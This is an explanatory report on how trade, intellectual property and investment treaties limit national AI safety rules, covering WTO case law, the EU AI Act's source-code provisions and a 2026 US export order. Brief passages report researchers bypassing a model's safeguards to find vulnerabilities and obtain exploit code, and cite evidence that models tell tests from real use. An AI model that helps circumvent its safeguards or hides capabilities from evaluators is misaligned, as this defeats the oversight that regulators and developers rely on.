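# How trade and intellectual property treaties limit national AI rules and let developers choose their jurisdiction

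## What treaties require of a country that regulates AI

Governments use trade, copyright and investment treaties to make promises to one another about how they will treat foreign goods, services, authors and companies. Most of these treaties predate the sale of large AI models, and few mention AI. They still apply to AI laws, because a law that decides which models a company may sell, or what it must disclose first, also decides what foreigners may sell.

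Treaty commitments matter for AI safety because they can limit what a government may demand of a foreign developer. They also leave room for regulatory arbitrage, in which a developer arranges an activity to fall under a more lenient country's rules while still serving the stricter country's market.

Until recently, there was little AI safety law for either problem to affect. Most AI risk management is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are starting to write some of it into law, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Treaties about AI add little so far. The only binding one is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that signing it gives countries no duties aimed at general-purpose models,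 the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. The treaty obligations that constrain AI laws therefore come mostly from treaties on other subjects.

### How a treaty binds a state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the basic rules. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state may not use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

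Neither article cancels the domestic law. An AI statute that conflicts with a trade agreement stays in force and officials keep applying it, but the state is in breach towards its treaty partners. National courts handle such conflicts differently. British courts apply a treaty only after Parliament has written it into a statute, while Dutch courts can set aside a statute that conflicts with certain treaty provisions. Congress barred private parties from using the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to challenge American laws, and the EU's Court of Justice, with narrow exceptions, refuses to test EU laws against them. A developer that objects to an AI law must usually persuade a government to complain on its behalf.

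A state that loses such a complaint changes its law through its own procedures. In April 2026, for example, the EU amended a regulation on biofuel crops to comply with a ruling in a dispute with Indonesia, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (EEAS, 2026). By then Indonesia had asked for the right to retaliate, and the EU had formally objected.

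### The agreements

The WTO, which began work in 1995 and has 166 members, administers a set of trade agreements. The oldest is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries negotiated in 1947 and which covers goods such as chips, robots and cars that contain AI. The WTO's 1998 guide, *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, sets out GATT's core rules. Most-favoured-nation treatment requires a government to give every treaty partner the best treatment it gives any country, so a government that waives a safety test for Japanese robots must waive it for Korean ones. National treatment requires a government to treat foreign goods, services or authors no worse than domestic ones, so it may not demand an audit of imported robots and exempt its own manufacturers. GATT also bans most quotas and prohibitions on imports and exports.

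The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, covers technical regulations, which are requirements that a product must meet before sale. Under Article 2.2, a regulation may not restrict trade more than is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. A non-discriminatory AI rule can therefore still breach the agreement if a less restrictive rule would achieve the same aim. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that governments already notify AI measures to the WTO's TBT Committee. Whether the agreement covers AI at all remains unsettled.

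Much AI reaches customers as a service over the internet, which brings it under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Only a few GATS duties, chiefly most-favoured-nation treatment and transparency, apply in every service sector. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, national treatment and market access apply only in the sectors a country has listed in its schedule of commitments. If a country has listed a sector without reservations, it may not cap the number of foreign suppliers. Two countries with identical AI laws can therefore be in different legal positions, depending on the commitments they made in the 1990s.

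The line between goods and services is blurred. Jones (2023), in *Digital disruption*, writes that a regulation for connected and autonomous vehicles might fall under TBT or GATS, and that some AI-driven services do not fit the WTO's classification at all. Jones expects governments to bring WTO disputes over national AI rules, and thinks panels will find it very hard to judge whether a rule discriminates unfairly while the technology is unsettled.

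The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) requires members to give copyright, patents and trade secrets a minimum level of protection. The duty to protect trade secrets is relevant whenever a law orders a developer to reveal how it built a model.

TRIPS incorporates most of the Berne Convention, an 1886 copyright treaty. Berne members must protect foreign authors as they protect their own, without requiring registration, and must grant certain minimum rights, including control over copying. Training a model involves copying works on a vast scale, so a country that wants to permit it needs a copyright exception that satisfies a treaty limit known as the three-step test. Berne has no effective enforcement procedure of its own, but countries can enforce the rules that TRIPS incorporates through the WTO's dispute system.

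Bilateral and regional trade agreements add promises among smaller groups of countries. GATT lets members of such a group favour one another if they free substantially all the trade between them. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, counted 214 regional agreements with provisions on digital trade by November 2023, five of which had provisions specifically on AI. These AI provisions are short and weak, committing the parties only to consider international principles, promote ethical frameworks or exchange information. The same agreements' protections for source code and commitments to free data flows are what can really constrain an AI regulator. Jones sees the influence of large technology firms in this pattern, as they have more expertise and better access to trade negotiators than consumer or labour groups do.

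Unlike all of these, investment treaties let a company sue a government directly before arbitrators. The company must be from one member state and have invested in another. It can win money from the host government, typically for taking its property or treating it unfairly. Building a data centre in the country probably counts as an investment, but only selling subscriptions from abroad may not.

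### Exceptions and borders

Each WTO agreement leaves governments some room to pursue public aims. GATT and GATS have general exceptions, which excuse a breach needed for aims such as health or public morals if the measure is applied fairly. A country that banned models able to help an amateur make a biological weapon would defend the ban as necessary to protect human life. TRIPS has no equivalent exception.

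*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that governments may take protective measures before the science on AI risk is settled, and that the precautionary principle helps them defend these measures but does not release them from trade and investment obligations. They still have to justify each measure under the treaty's own tests.

The security exception gives governments more freedom, because it excuses measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security interests. The wording in *The General Agreement On Tariffs And Trade*, "which it considers necessary", leaves much of the judgement to the state. But the exception covers only measures that concern nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or that are taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". Case law determines how far a panel may check that a measure fits one of these categories. *Sovereign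 by necessity* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the American government required a licence for any export of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. If a trading partner challenged such a control, the American government would almost certainly invoke the security exception.

Territoriality is the principle that a country's law, especially its copyright law, governs only acts done in that country. If a developer copies a million novels onto servers in Singapore to train a model, Singapore's copyright law governs the copying, even if every author is French. Governments can respond with an extraterritorial rule, which imposes consequences at home for conduct abroad, but their treaty commitments affect which consequences they may impose.

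### Who may complain, and what losing costs

Only governments can bring a WTO case. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a case begins with consultations. If these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, the complaining government can ask for a panel, normally of three specialists. The other government can delay the panel by one meeting but cannot prevent it.

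A panel that finds a breach recommends that the losing country bring its measure into line, but it cannot repeal the law or impose a fine. The country then has a reasonable period to comply, which as a guideline should not exceed 15 months. If it does not comply, it may choose to offer compensation. If it does neither, the winner can get permission to suspend some of its trade promises to the loser, up to a level equivalent to the harm. The winner should begin in the same sector, but if that would be ineffective, it may suspend promises in other sectors or under other agreements. A country that lost a case about AI services could therefore face tariffs on its wine. The EU received such permission against the United States in a dispute over olives, according to *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*, a WTO notice copied by SUFE, a Shanghai university.

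None of these steps compensates for harm done before the deadline. A government that values an AI rule enough can keep it and accept the retaliation. WTO members agreed to treat this as temporary, but no one can force it to end.

The WTO's dispute system has also had no working court of appeal since December 2019. Its Appellate Body should have seven judges, three of whom hear each case. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so a single objection can block an appointment, and the United States has objected every time. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, as the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records. The United States refused again. It says the appeal judges created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed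 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. Because the Appellate Body's seats are vacant, appeals stay pending indefinitely, and a losing government can block a report by appealing. The United States did this in February 2026, after a panel ruled on its tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Some members have agreed to use arbitration instead of appeals in disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. Whether a ruling on an AI law would be binding therefore depends on which countries are in the dispute.

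The rules still matter. Robert Wolfe told a Canadian parliamentary committee in October 2026 that panels still work and that most members comply much of the time, an argument published on the Trade β Blog as *Why a stronger WTO is needed* (2026). He cited a WTO estimate that 72 per cent of goods trade still takes place on most-favoured-nation terms. The figure is some evidence that members follow the rules out of habit, but it does not show what a government would do after losing a case it cared about.

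Governments can also face trade penalties without losing a case. The United States has put an extra 25 per cent duty on most Brazilian goods after an investigation under its own trade statute, leaving Brazil to go to the WTO. A government drafting an AI law that American developers dislike may worry more about a tariff like this than about a WTO panel report.

### Moving the work, the lawsuit or the negotiation

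People use "forum shopping" loosely for several manoeuvres. One is regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity so that a different country's law applies to it. The form that matters most here is training-location shopping, or choosing where to train an AI model because of the law that applies there.

A company can change who will judge its activity, without moving that activity, by choosing a different court or treaty. A developer might sue in the country whose judges seem friendlier, which lawyers call forum shopping. It might also hold its foreign business through a subsidiary in a country with a generous investment treaty, which they call treaty shopping.

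In forum shifting, a state moves a negotiation or dispute to another international body or treaty where it expects a better result. The best-known case is the American-led effort in the 1980s to bring intellectual property into trade negotiations, which produced TRIPS. Companies lobby for such moves but cannot make them alone.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A country can reduce arbitrage by regulating what enters its market instead of what happens within its borders. But this doesn't stop a government from taking the same subject to another forum and negotiating a treaty there that forbids the market rule.

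### A model trained in country B

Suppose country A forbids developers to train a model above a certain size until a state inspector has reviewed their safety plan. A developer rents a data centre in country B, which has no such rule, trains the model there and offers it to customers in A over the internet. A's government wants to block the model. B's government objects that A has promised to let B's companies sell in A.

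The first steps of this argument are sound. Country A may regulate training on its own territory. A developer that trains in country B breaks no law there, and it breaks no law of A either if A's statute covers only training in A. A can amend the statute to bar the sale in A of any model that has not had the required review, wherever it was trained. States may generally set conditions for entry to their own markets, subject to their treaty commitments.

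The argument starts with what A has promised. If the model comes inside a robot, the treaties on goods, GATT and TBT, apply. If customers use it through a subscription, it looks like a service, and A's main duties depend on what A listed in its GATS schedule. If customers download the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, lawyers can argue that they are supplied as a good or as a service. If A made no commitment for the service, B loses most of its case.

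Suppose that A did make one, or that the model counts as a good. B will argue that two models that perform alike should be treated the same, and that A is rejecting one because of how it was trained. A's law is a process-based rule, which admits or bars a product because of how it was made, whatever the finished product is like. According to the US International Trade Administration, TBT covers production methods that relate to a product's characteristics, and A can reply that training shapes everything a model does. This seems a reasonable defense of a safety review. It would be weaker if A's rule protected authors, since a model trained on unlicensed books may behave just like one trained on licensed books.

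B can also argue that A should test the finished model instead, which would restrict trade less. A can respond with evidence from Bengio and colleagues, who report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It is an open question whether a panel would accept this as a reason to control training and, if not, whether the general or security exceptions would justify A's rule.

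The last steps are again more certain. The developer cannot bring the WTO case itself, and B may decide that the dispute is not worth pursuing. If B wins, A can keep its rule and accept retaliation. Unless the two countries have agreed to arbitrate appeals, A can also appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. A can therefore refuse the model, but it cannot know in advance what the consequences will be. It would be legally safer for A to test every finished model in the same way, wherever the developer trained it, but A would then give up the control over training that its statute was meant to secure.

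## Testing a national AI safety rule against World Trade Organization law

Suppose country A takes the legally safer course and tests finished models. Its new statute contains two rules. Under the testing rule, no one may offer a general-purpose model in A that was trained with more than a set amount of computing until A's AI institute has tested it for dangerous capabilities. The inspection rule bars every model from any country whose government refuses to let A's inspectors visit developers there. Country B refuses, so A bars its developers' models, including one that would probably pass the test, and B complains to the WTO.

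No WTO panel has ruled on an AI law, so A's lawyers would have to reason mainly from disputes about online betting, shrimp, transit through Russia and steel.

### Robot, online service or download

GATT and the TBT Agreement cover a model that runs inside a robot, and GATS covers one that customers use online. If a robot sends its camera images to a data centre where the model runs, A is regulating both a good and a service. WTO appeal judges decided in 1997, in disputes about magazines and bananas, that a single measure can fall under the goods and services agreements at once, so A might have to satisfy both.

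Downloadable weights are the hardest to classify as a good or a service. They seem like a service because they have no physical form and don't pass through customs, but the customer gets a copy of the product, as with software on a disc. A's lawyers might borrow a distinction from American export law, though a WTO panel would not have to follow it. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), handing over weights probably releases controlled technology, whereas the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

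Some governments used to argue that the TBT Agreement did not cover digital rules. They seem to have stopped, according to the WTO committee records examined in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025). When China objected to the EU's AI Act, for example, the EU answered the objections without disputing that the agreement covered AI.

### Market access and the gambling case

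B would first claim that A promised to let B's companies in. The leading case on such promises for online services is *US–Gambling*, which Antigua and Barbuda brought in 2003 against American laws that banned betting over the internet.

The United States had opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" to foreign suppliers without limits in its GATS schedule. It said it had never meant to include gambling, but the Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the commitment covered it, because the standard classification that countries used to draft their schedules put gambling under that heading. The Appellate Body also held that a complete ban on supplying a service online amounts to a quota of zero, which breaks a promise not to limit the number of suppliers.

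Many WTO members opened "computer and related services" to foreign suppliers in the 1990s, so country A may have made a promise that covers AI models without knowing it. The Appellate Body reasoned similarly in 2009, when it decided that China's promise on distributing sound recordings covered music sold online. But A could reply that a model giving medical or legal advice supplies medical or legal services, for which it may have promised much less.

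The testing rule should comply with the market-access article of GATS, because the article prohibits numerical limits, such as quotas on suppliers or transactions, and a safety test is a condition of quality. Country A would still have to run the test reasonably and impartially, and its institute would have to decide each application within a reasonable time. Meeting that deadline could be hard for an understaffed institute facing several major releases a month.

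The inspection rule does worse because it sets a quota of zero for B's suppliers. The AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI raise a similar problem. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) found that they could conflict with both agreements.

### Discrimination

Next, B would claim that A favours its own developers, or those of other countries, over B's. Panels first ask whether the products or services are "like" each other, which mostly means whether they compete for the same customers. They then ask whether A's rule worsens the conditions of competition for B's products or services.

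The testing rule treats every developer alike on paper, but its computing threshold could apply only to foreign developers if A's own companies all train models just below it. That effect can be enough to breach GATT or GATS, and A would then need to justify the rule under one of the general exceptions. The TBT Agreement is more lenient at this stage, because it allows a rule to disadvantage foreign products if the disadvantage comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction.

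The United States lost a World Trade Organization case in 2012 over its ban on clove cigarettes, which mostly came from Indonesia. It had banned them because their flavour attracted young smokers, but it had exempted menthol cigarettes, which mostly came from American factories. A country that uses a computing threshold in its AI rule should therefore keep a record of why it chose that threshold, and be able to show that the risks rise with computing power.

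The most serious problem with the inspection rule is discrimination. A would admit a model from country C but reject an equally safe one from B because of what B's government had refused to do. That is hard to reconcile with most-favoured-nation treatment, which A would usually owe B even if A had promised no market access for AI.

### International standards

If the TBT Agreement applies, A must base its rule on relevant international standards where they exist, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rule's aim. Panels presume that a rule following such a standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

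There are many candidate standards. da Fonseca Azevedo counted 31 published AI standards and 36 in development from the joint committee of two standards bodies, ISO and IEC, in August 2024. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify compliance. But certification does not show whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so A could reasonably argue that the standard is ineffective for A's purpose. The Appellate Body's ruling in a 2002 dispute over sardine labelling also helps A, because it requires the complaining country to prove that a standard would work.

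A might prefer to persuade other countries to adopt its test as an international standard. The TBT Agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count, so da Fonseca Azevedo thinks governments could choose the one that suits them. The body must be at least formally open to all WTO members, but few countries from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia take part in the ISO and IEC committee, and an American organization chaired it in 2024.

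The presumption also protects only rules that pursue an aim the agreement names, such as national security, health or the prevention of deception, and that closely match the standard. Panels have read "standard" strictly, including when Australia relied on health guidelines to defend its tobacco packaging rules. When the EU notified the AI Act to the WTO in November 2021, it listed the Act's aims as consumer protection, health and safety, quality requirements and harmonisation. Da Fonseca Azevedo thinks the Act could benefit from the presumption, depending on how the EU uses standards. This seems optimistic for quality requirements and harmonisation, which the agreement does not name.

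### Necessity

A must also show that it needs its rules. Under the TBT Agreement, this is part of deciding whether there is a breach, while under GATT and GATS it comes up when a government relies on a general exception. The reasoning is much the same. A panel considers how important the aim is, how much the rules contribute to it and how much they restrict trade. It then compares the rules with less restrictive alternatives that the complaining country proposes.

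In *US–Gambling*, the United States said its bans protected public morals and public order from organised crime, money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. The panel accepted those aims but ruled that the bans were not necessary, because the United States had refused to discuss alternatives with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed that ruling on the ground that talks with an unpredictable outcome are not an alternative to a law. B therefore could not defeat A's rules at this step just by showing that A had never tried to negotiate.

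If A's rule targets AI that manipulates people or poses as a child's friend, A might defend it better under the public morals exception than under the exception for human life, because panels give each society considerable freedom to define its own morals.

The testing rule is weakest where A insists on using its own institute. Under the TBT Agreement, members must accept test results from other countries whenever possible, if they are satisfied that those tests give equivalent assurance. B could say that its government has already tested the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for instance, promises the American government early access to important new models and their safeguards so that it can test both before a broad release. A could answer that it has not seen the results, or that the tests covered different dangers. If B offered to share everything, A would need a better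 reason to repeat the tests.

Updates create another difficulty, because once a product has passed, the TBT Agreement limits any retest after a change to what the regulator needs to check that the product still complies. This limit suits products that rarely change better than a model whose developer keeps adjusting it. Anthropic, for example, added a new safety classifier, a smaller system that blocks dangerous requests, to its Fable 5 model within three weeks of launch. A could probably retest the safeguards after a change like that, but might struggle to justify repeating the whole assessment.

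B would ask why A needs to inspect a developer whose model has passed the tests. A's best answer is that tests can miss dangers, as evidence from Bengio and colleagues indicates, and that training records and staff might reveal them. A panel could well accept that, but it might still ask why A bars a developer that is willing to admit the inspectors when only its government objects.

### Fair application and the shrimp case

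Even a necessary measure fails under the general exceptions if the government applies it in a way that is arbitrary, unjustifiable or a disguised restriction on trade. The United States lost *US–Gambling* on this point because one of its statutes appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that foreign companies had the same right. A could lose in the same way if it exempted models made by its national laboratory or a favoured local company.

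The inspection rule depends more on *US–Shrimp*, the main case on process-based rules. Shrimp nets also drown sea turtles, so American boats had to fit a device that lets turtles escape. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as having a comparable programme. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, pointing out that the shrimp itself was the same.

The original panel thought that no exception could cover a ban designed to change other countries' policies. The Appellate Body disagreed in 1998, reasoning that governments often make access to their markets depend on the exporting country's policies, and that the exceptions would be of little use if they excluded every such measure. It also noted that the turtles migrated through American waters, which gave the United States a connection to harm done elsewhere, but it did not decide whether such a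 connection was always necessary.

The Americans still lost, because of how they had run the scheme:

- They demanded essentially the same programme as their own, whatever the conditions in the exporting country.
- They turned away shrimp caught with the approved device if it came from an uncertified country.
- They negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the four that complained.
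- They gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the complainants four months.
- They gave rejected countries no hearing, no written reasons and no appeal.

The United States kept the ban and changed its guidelines to accept comparably effective programmes. It also began serious negotiations on a turtle agreement with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the revised scheme and lost in 2001.

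The inspection rule repeats several of the original mistakes. It excludes a developer that is willing to cooperate if the developer's government refuses, and it does not allow any substitute for a visit by A's own inspectors. To improve its chances, A could admit individual developers that cooperate, accept reports from an inspectorate that both countries trust, and offer every country the same negotiations and the same time to prepare. It could also give reasons for each refusal and allow appeals. A has a good case that the rule protects people at home, since its residents would use the model. Its case would be weaker if the inspections were meant to protect people in B.

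### What Antigua won

The United States did not repeal its betting laws. Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and the United States proposed $500,000. In 2007 arbitrators set the amount at $21 million. Taxing American goods would mainly hurt Antigua, a small island that imports most of what it needs, so the arbitrators let it suspend its protection of American copyrights, patents and trademarks instead. WTO members gave final approval in 2013, but Antigua kept pressing for a settlement and did not use the permission.

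The United States also announced that it would withdraw its commitment on gambling. GATS allows this if a country compensates the other countries affected, and the United States reached deals with the EU and others by opening different sectors.

A large country might consider a similar amount small compared with the value it places on an AI safety rule. Retaliation against intellectual property might hurt A more if it were home to large software companies, because B could let its own firms copy those companies' products up to the permitted amount.

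### The security exception

If the general exceptions fail, A could argue that it acted for its essential security. A panel first interpreted this exception in 2019, in *Russia–Traffic in Transit*. Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and it argued, with United States support, that no panel could review a decision about its security.

In a 2019 dispute with Ukraine, a World Trade Organization panel rejected Russia's argument that each state alone decides when the security exception applies. The panel held that a state may largely define its own security interests, but must do so in good faith, and that its measures must have some plausible connection with those interests. The panel decides whether there is a war or an "emergency in international relations", which it described as armed conflict, the threat of it, or a serious crisis in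 or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not count. Russia still won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in crisis since 2014.

The United States was less successful in defending its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, which it said protected industries its armed forces needed. In December 2022, panels ruled against it in complaints brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, finding that a worldwide glut of steel was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. Later that month, in a dispute about origin labels, another panel reached the same conclusion about American tensions with China over Hong Kong. The United States appealed the rulings to the Appellate Body, which had no members, so none became binding.

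These decisions do not help A much. A general fear that AI will help terrorists, though serious, isn't obviously a crisis between states. A would have a stronger case if B had used AI to attack its power grid. For models that count as goods, A could instead rely on the TBT Agreement, which lists national security among the aims a regulation may pursue. Lachmann recounts that when India argued that its telecoms rules fell outside the agreement because they concerned national security, the United States pointed to this list. A would not have to prove an emergency, but it would still have to show that the rule restricted trade no more than necessary.

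### The American order of June 2026

The United States has already restricted AI models on security grounds. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to foreign nationals. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

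Anthropic says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave that task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, a panel might ask how the ban protected American security when foreigners could get the same help elsewhere.

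The American government cited national security, which would also be its natural defence at the WTO. A trading partner would first have to show that the order broke a WTO obligation. That is not simple, because GATT bans most restrictions on exports of goods but GATS has no equivalent general ban for services, and Anthropic's customers were using the models online. The WTO case might therefore depend on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt, which is similar to a question Harvard Law Review raised under American law.

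If a panel reached the security exception, the breadth of the order would be a problem. Harvard Law Review notes that the government's letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. Yet the letter cut off all foreign nationals and did not specify which military uses the government feared. The United States could perhaps claim an emergency in its relations with some of those countries, but it would have trouble claiming one with Japan or Germany.

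WTO law gives very little protection against a short, sudden ban. The controls lasted 18 days, less than a third of the normal 60-day consultation period, so WTO rules would not have helped a foreign customer in June.

A more lasting arrangement also followed the order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a "voluntary framework" for advanced models that the administration reportedly completed in early August but did not publish. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) points out that by October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does stop them, American developers cannot give country A's institute a model to test and so cannot comply with A's law, and A would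 be shutting out American models because of a decision made in Washington.

### Complaints so far

By late 2025, no government had brought a formal WTO dispute over another's AI rule. Governments had instead raised concerns in the Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Committee, where they can question one another's regulations, often before the rules take effect. Lachmann counted 47 such concerns about digital products by the summer of 2025, more than half of them raised since 2020. China, the EU or the United States took part in all but one.

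China raised the EU's AI Act at the World Trade Organization in March 2022, while the Act was still a proposal. It made eight points, including that the definition of an AI system was too broad and that the penalties needed changing. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China later dropped its request for a new definition, and the final Act kept a broad one. Lachmann concludes that the EU used the exchange to explain its law rather than to seek advice.

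Objections often fail to change a law that a government cares about. Other members had raised concerns about China's cybersecurity law 26 times by November 2025, with no sign that China would change it. Lachmann suggests that no one sues because a losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and because the complaining government may want to keep the option of passing a similar law itself.

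The closest WTO dispute to an AI case is China's December 2022 complaint about American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. China says the controls break the rules on most-favoured-nation treatment and export restrictions, and that their real purpose is to preserve America's technological lead. It has expanded the complaint several times, most recently in January 2025, but the case has not gone to a panel. In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) considers both the alleged breach and the security defence surprisingly close calls, but finds support in early GATT disputes for treating the security exception as a powerful defence.

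### Ample room or too much doubt

The panels and judges in these disputes rarely found a government's aim illegitimate. They allowed the United States to protect turtles and restrict gambling, and ruled against it because it treated some foreigners unfairly. An optimist can conclude that country A can have its test if it drafts the law carefully. Da Fonseca Azevedo goes further and recommends that governments use the TBT Agreement's procedures to improve their AI rules.

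Others worry that governments can know little in advance about how WTO law would treat their rules. Chen (2025), in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, argues that many measures governments might take against AI-driven job losses are "prohibited or clouded by legal uncertainty". Chen's examples include import restrictions, tariffs and subsidies, which are much harder to defend than a safety test, but some of the same uncertainty applies to the test. WTO law sorts trade into goods and services and then into sectors, and a general-purpose model doesn't fit well into any of these categories, so A's lawyers could not even be confident about which agreement applies to a download.

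There is little evidence so far that this doubt has stopped a government from passing an AI safety rule. The EU adopted the AI Act over China's objections, and the United States imposed its June order overnight. Both are large enough to absorb retaliation, however. Deterrence would be most likely in smaller countries, where it would be hard to see because the deterred laws would never be proposed. Trade lawyers can reduce the doubt about a testing rule by drafting it to apply equally to domestic developers and to accept reliable foreign test results. An inspection rule aimed at whole countries would remain legally risky, however well it was drafted.

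## Trade clauses on source code and the EU AI Act

An AI law that treats all developers alike has a fair chance of surviving a WTO complaint, but it may still violate a newer kind of trade commitment. Since 2018, governments have signed trade agreements with a source-code clause, which is a promise not to demand a company's source code (the human-readable text of its software) as a condition of market access. The law professor Kristina Irion points out in *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) that such a clause applies even to measures that neither discriminate nor keep anyone out of the market. A regulator can therefore violate it by demanding code from every developer, domestic and foreign.

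Governments designed the clause to prevent forced technology transfer, in which a country makes a foreign company reveal its technology as a condition of doing business there. Western complaints about this practice have mostly concerned China. Yet the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States have written the clause into agreements with one another, although they are not accused of the practice. According to Irion, they treat the clause as a model that will strengthen their position in later negotiations with others. China opposes such a rule at the WTO, and the United States stopped supporting one there in October 2023.

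### The trade department's requests

The EU and Britain signed their Trade and Cooperation Agreement in December 2020, while the European Commission was drafting the AI Act. Article 207 of the agreement bars each side from requiring access to source code owned by a person or company of the other. In June 2022 Irion asked the Commission's trade department for its legal assessments of such clauses. The correspondence in *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs* (Irion, 2022) shows that the request partly succeeded. In 2023 the news site Euractiv reported in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes* that, according to internal documents obtained by Irion, the trade department had asked for changes to the draft Act.

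The key document was a note of 9 April 2021. Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, an issue of a trade newsletter, quotes Euractiv's account of it. The trade officials thanked the digital policy department for amending the rules on technical documentation, then asked for more:

- Notified bodies, the independent auditors that check some AI systems before sale, should not have "full" access to source code, and should see it only to assess whether a high-risk system complied with the Act.
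- Market surveillance authorities, which police products already on the market, should not have "full" access either.
- Both should have to keep any code they saw confidential.

The Commission made all of these changes before publishing its proposal later that month.

Euractiv reports that the officials wanted to bring the Act into line with the agreement with Britain, which is strong evidence that the clause affected the Act's wording but weaker evidence that regulators lost anything they needed. Article 207 forbids any compulsory access unless an exception applies, so deleting the word "full" does not satisfy it. The edits mainly made the exceptions easier to use. Article 207 extends the general exceptions to certification procedures, and a government relying on them usually has to show that its measure is necessary. This is easier if it uses the code only to check compliance and keeps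 it secret.

The change also benefited companies that Article 207 does not protect. The EU had made similar promises to Japan, but it had no trade agreement containing a source-code clause with the United States, where most of the largest AI developers are based. It could have demanded more from American companies, though singling them out would have raised most-favoured-nation problems. Instead, it wrote one rule for all companies, so its promise to Britain also limited what regulators could ask of American companies.

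The Commission was reluctant to publish its officials' reasoning. In April 2023 a non-governmental organisation made a separate request for the trade department's papers on the Act. The Commission withheld two documents entirely and parts of two others, saying that the withheld material could help the EU's negotiating partners in talks on digital trade. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access* (2024) records that the Commission released more in September 2024, after the EU had adopted the Act.

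### The conditions in Article 74(13)

The final Act lets a market surveillance authority see the source code of a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, but only after a reasoned request. The European Commission's *Article 74* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, sets two further conditions:

- The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity.
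- The authority must have exhausted tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) stress in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems* that an authority must satisfy both conditions and that the Act gives no further detail on how to apply them.

Suppose an authority suspects that a hiring tool rejects older applicants. It would start with the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, to which Article 74(12) gives it full access where relevant and necessary. It could then run the tool on invented applications. It could ask for the source code only if it still could not tell whether the tool complied. The article still grants "full" access to documents and data, though the trade department had removed that word for source code.

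Trade law does not explain all of this. The second condition was not in the requests Euractiv described or in the Commission's April 2021 proposal. It appeared later, during negotiations between the Council and the European Parliament. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou note that large technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, had raised concerns about trade secrets. The rule for notified bodies changed more. The proposal let them request source code, but Annex VII of the final Act instead lets them request the trained model and its relevant parameters, again only after other means have failed.

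*Digital simplification package AI* (2025), by the European trade association DIGITALEUROPE, calls for removing the Act's source-code provisions. EU legislators kept them when they amended the Act in July 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the power to request source code for most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. But the same amendments postpone the duties for high-risk systems, so authorities will have little reason to ask for source code until those duties apply.

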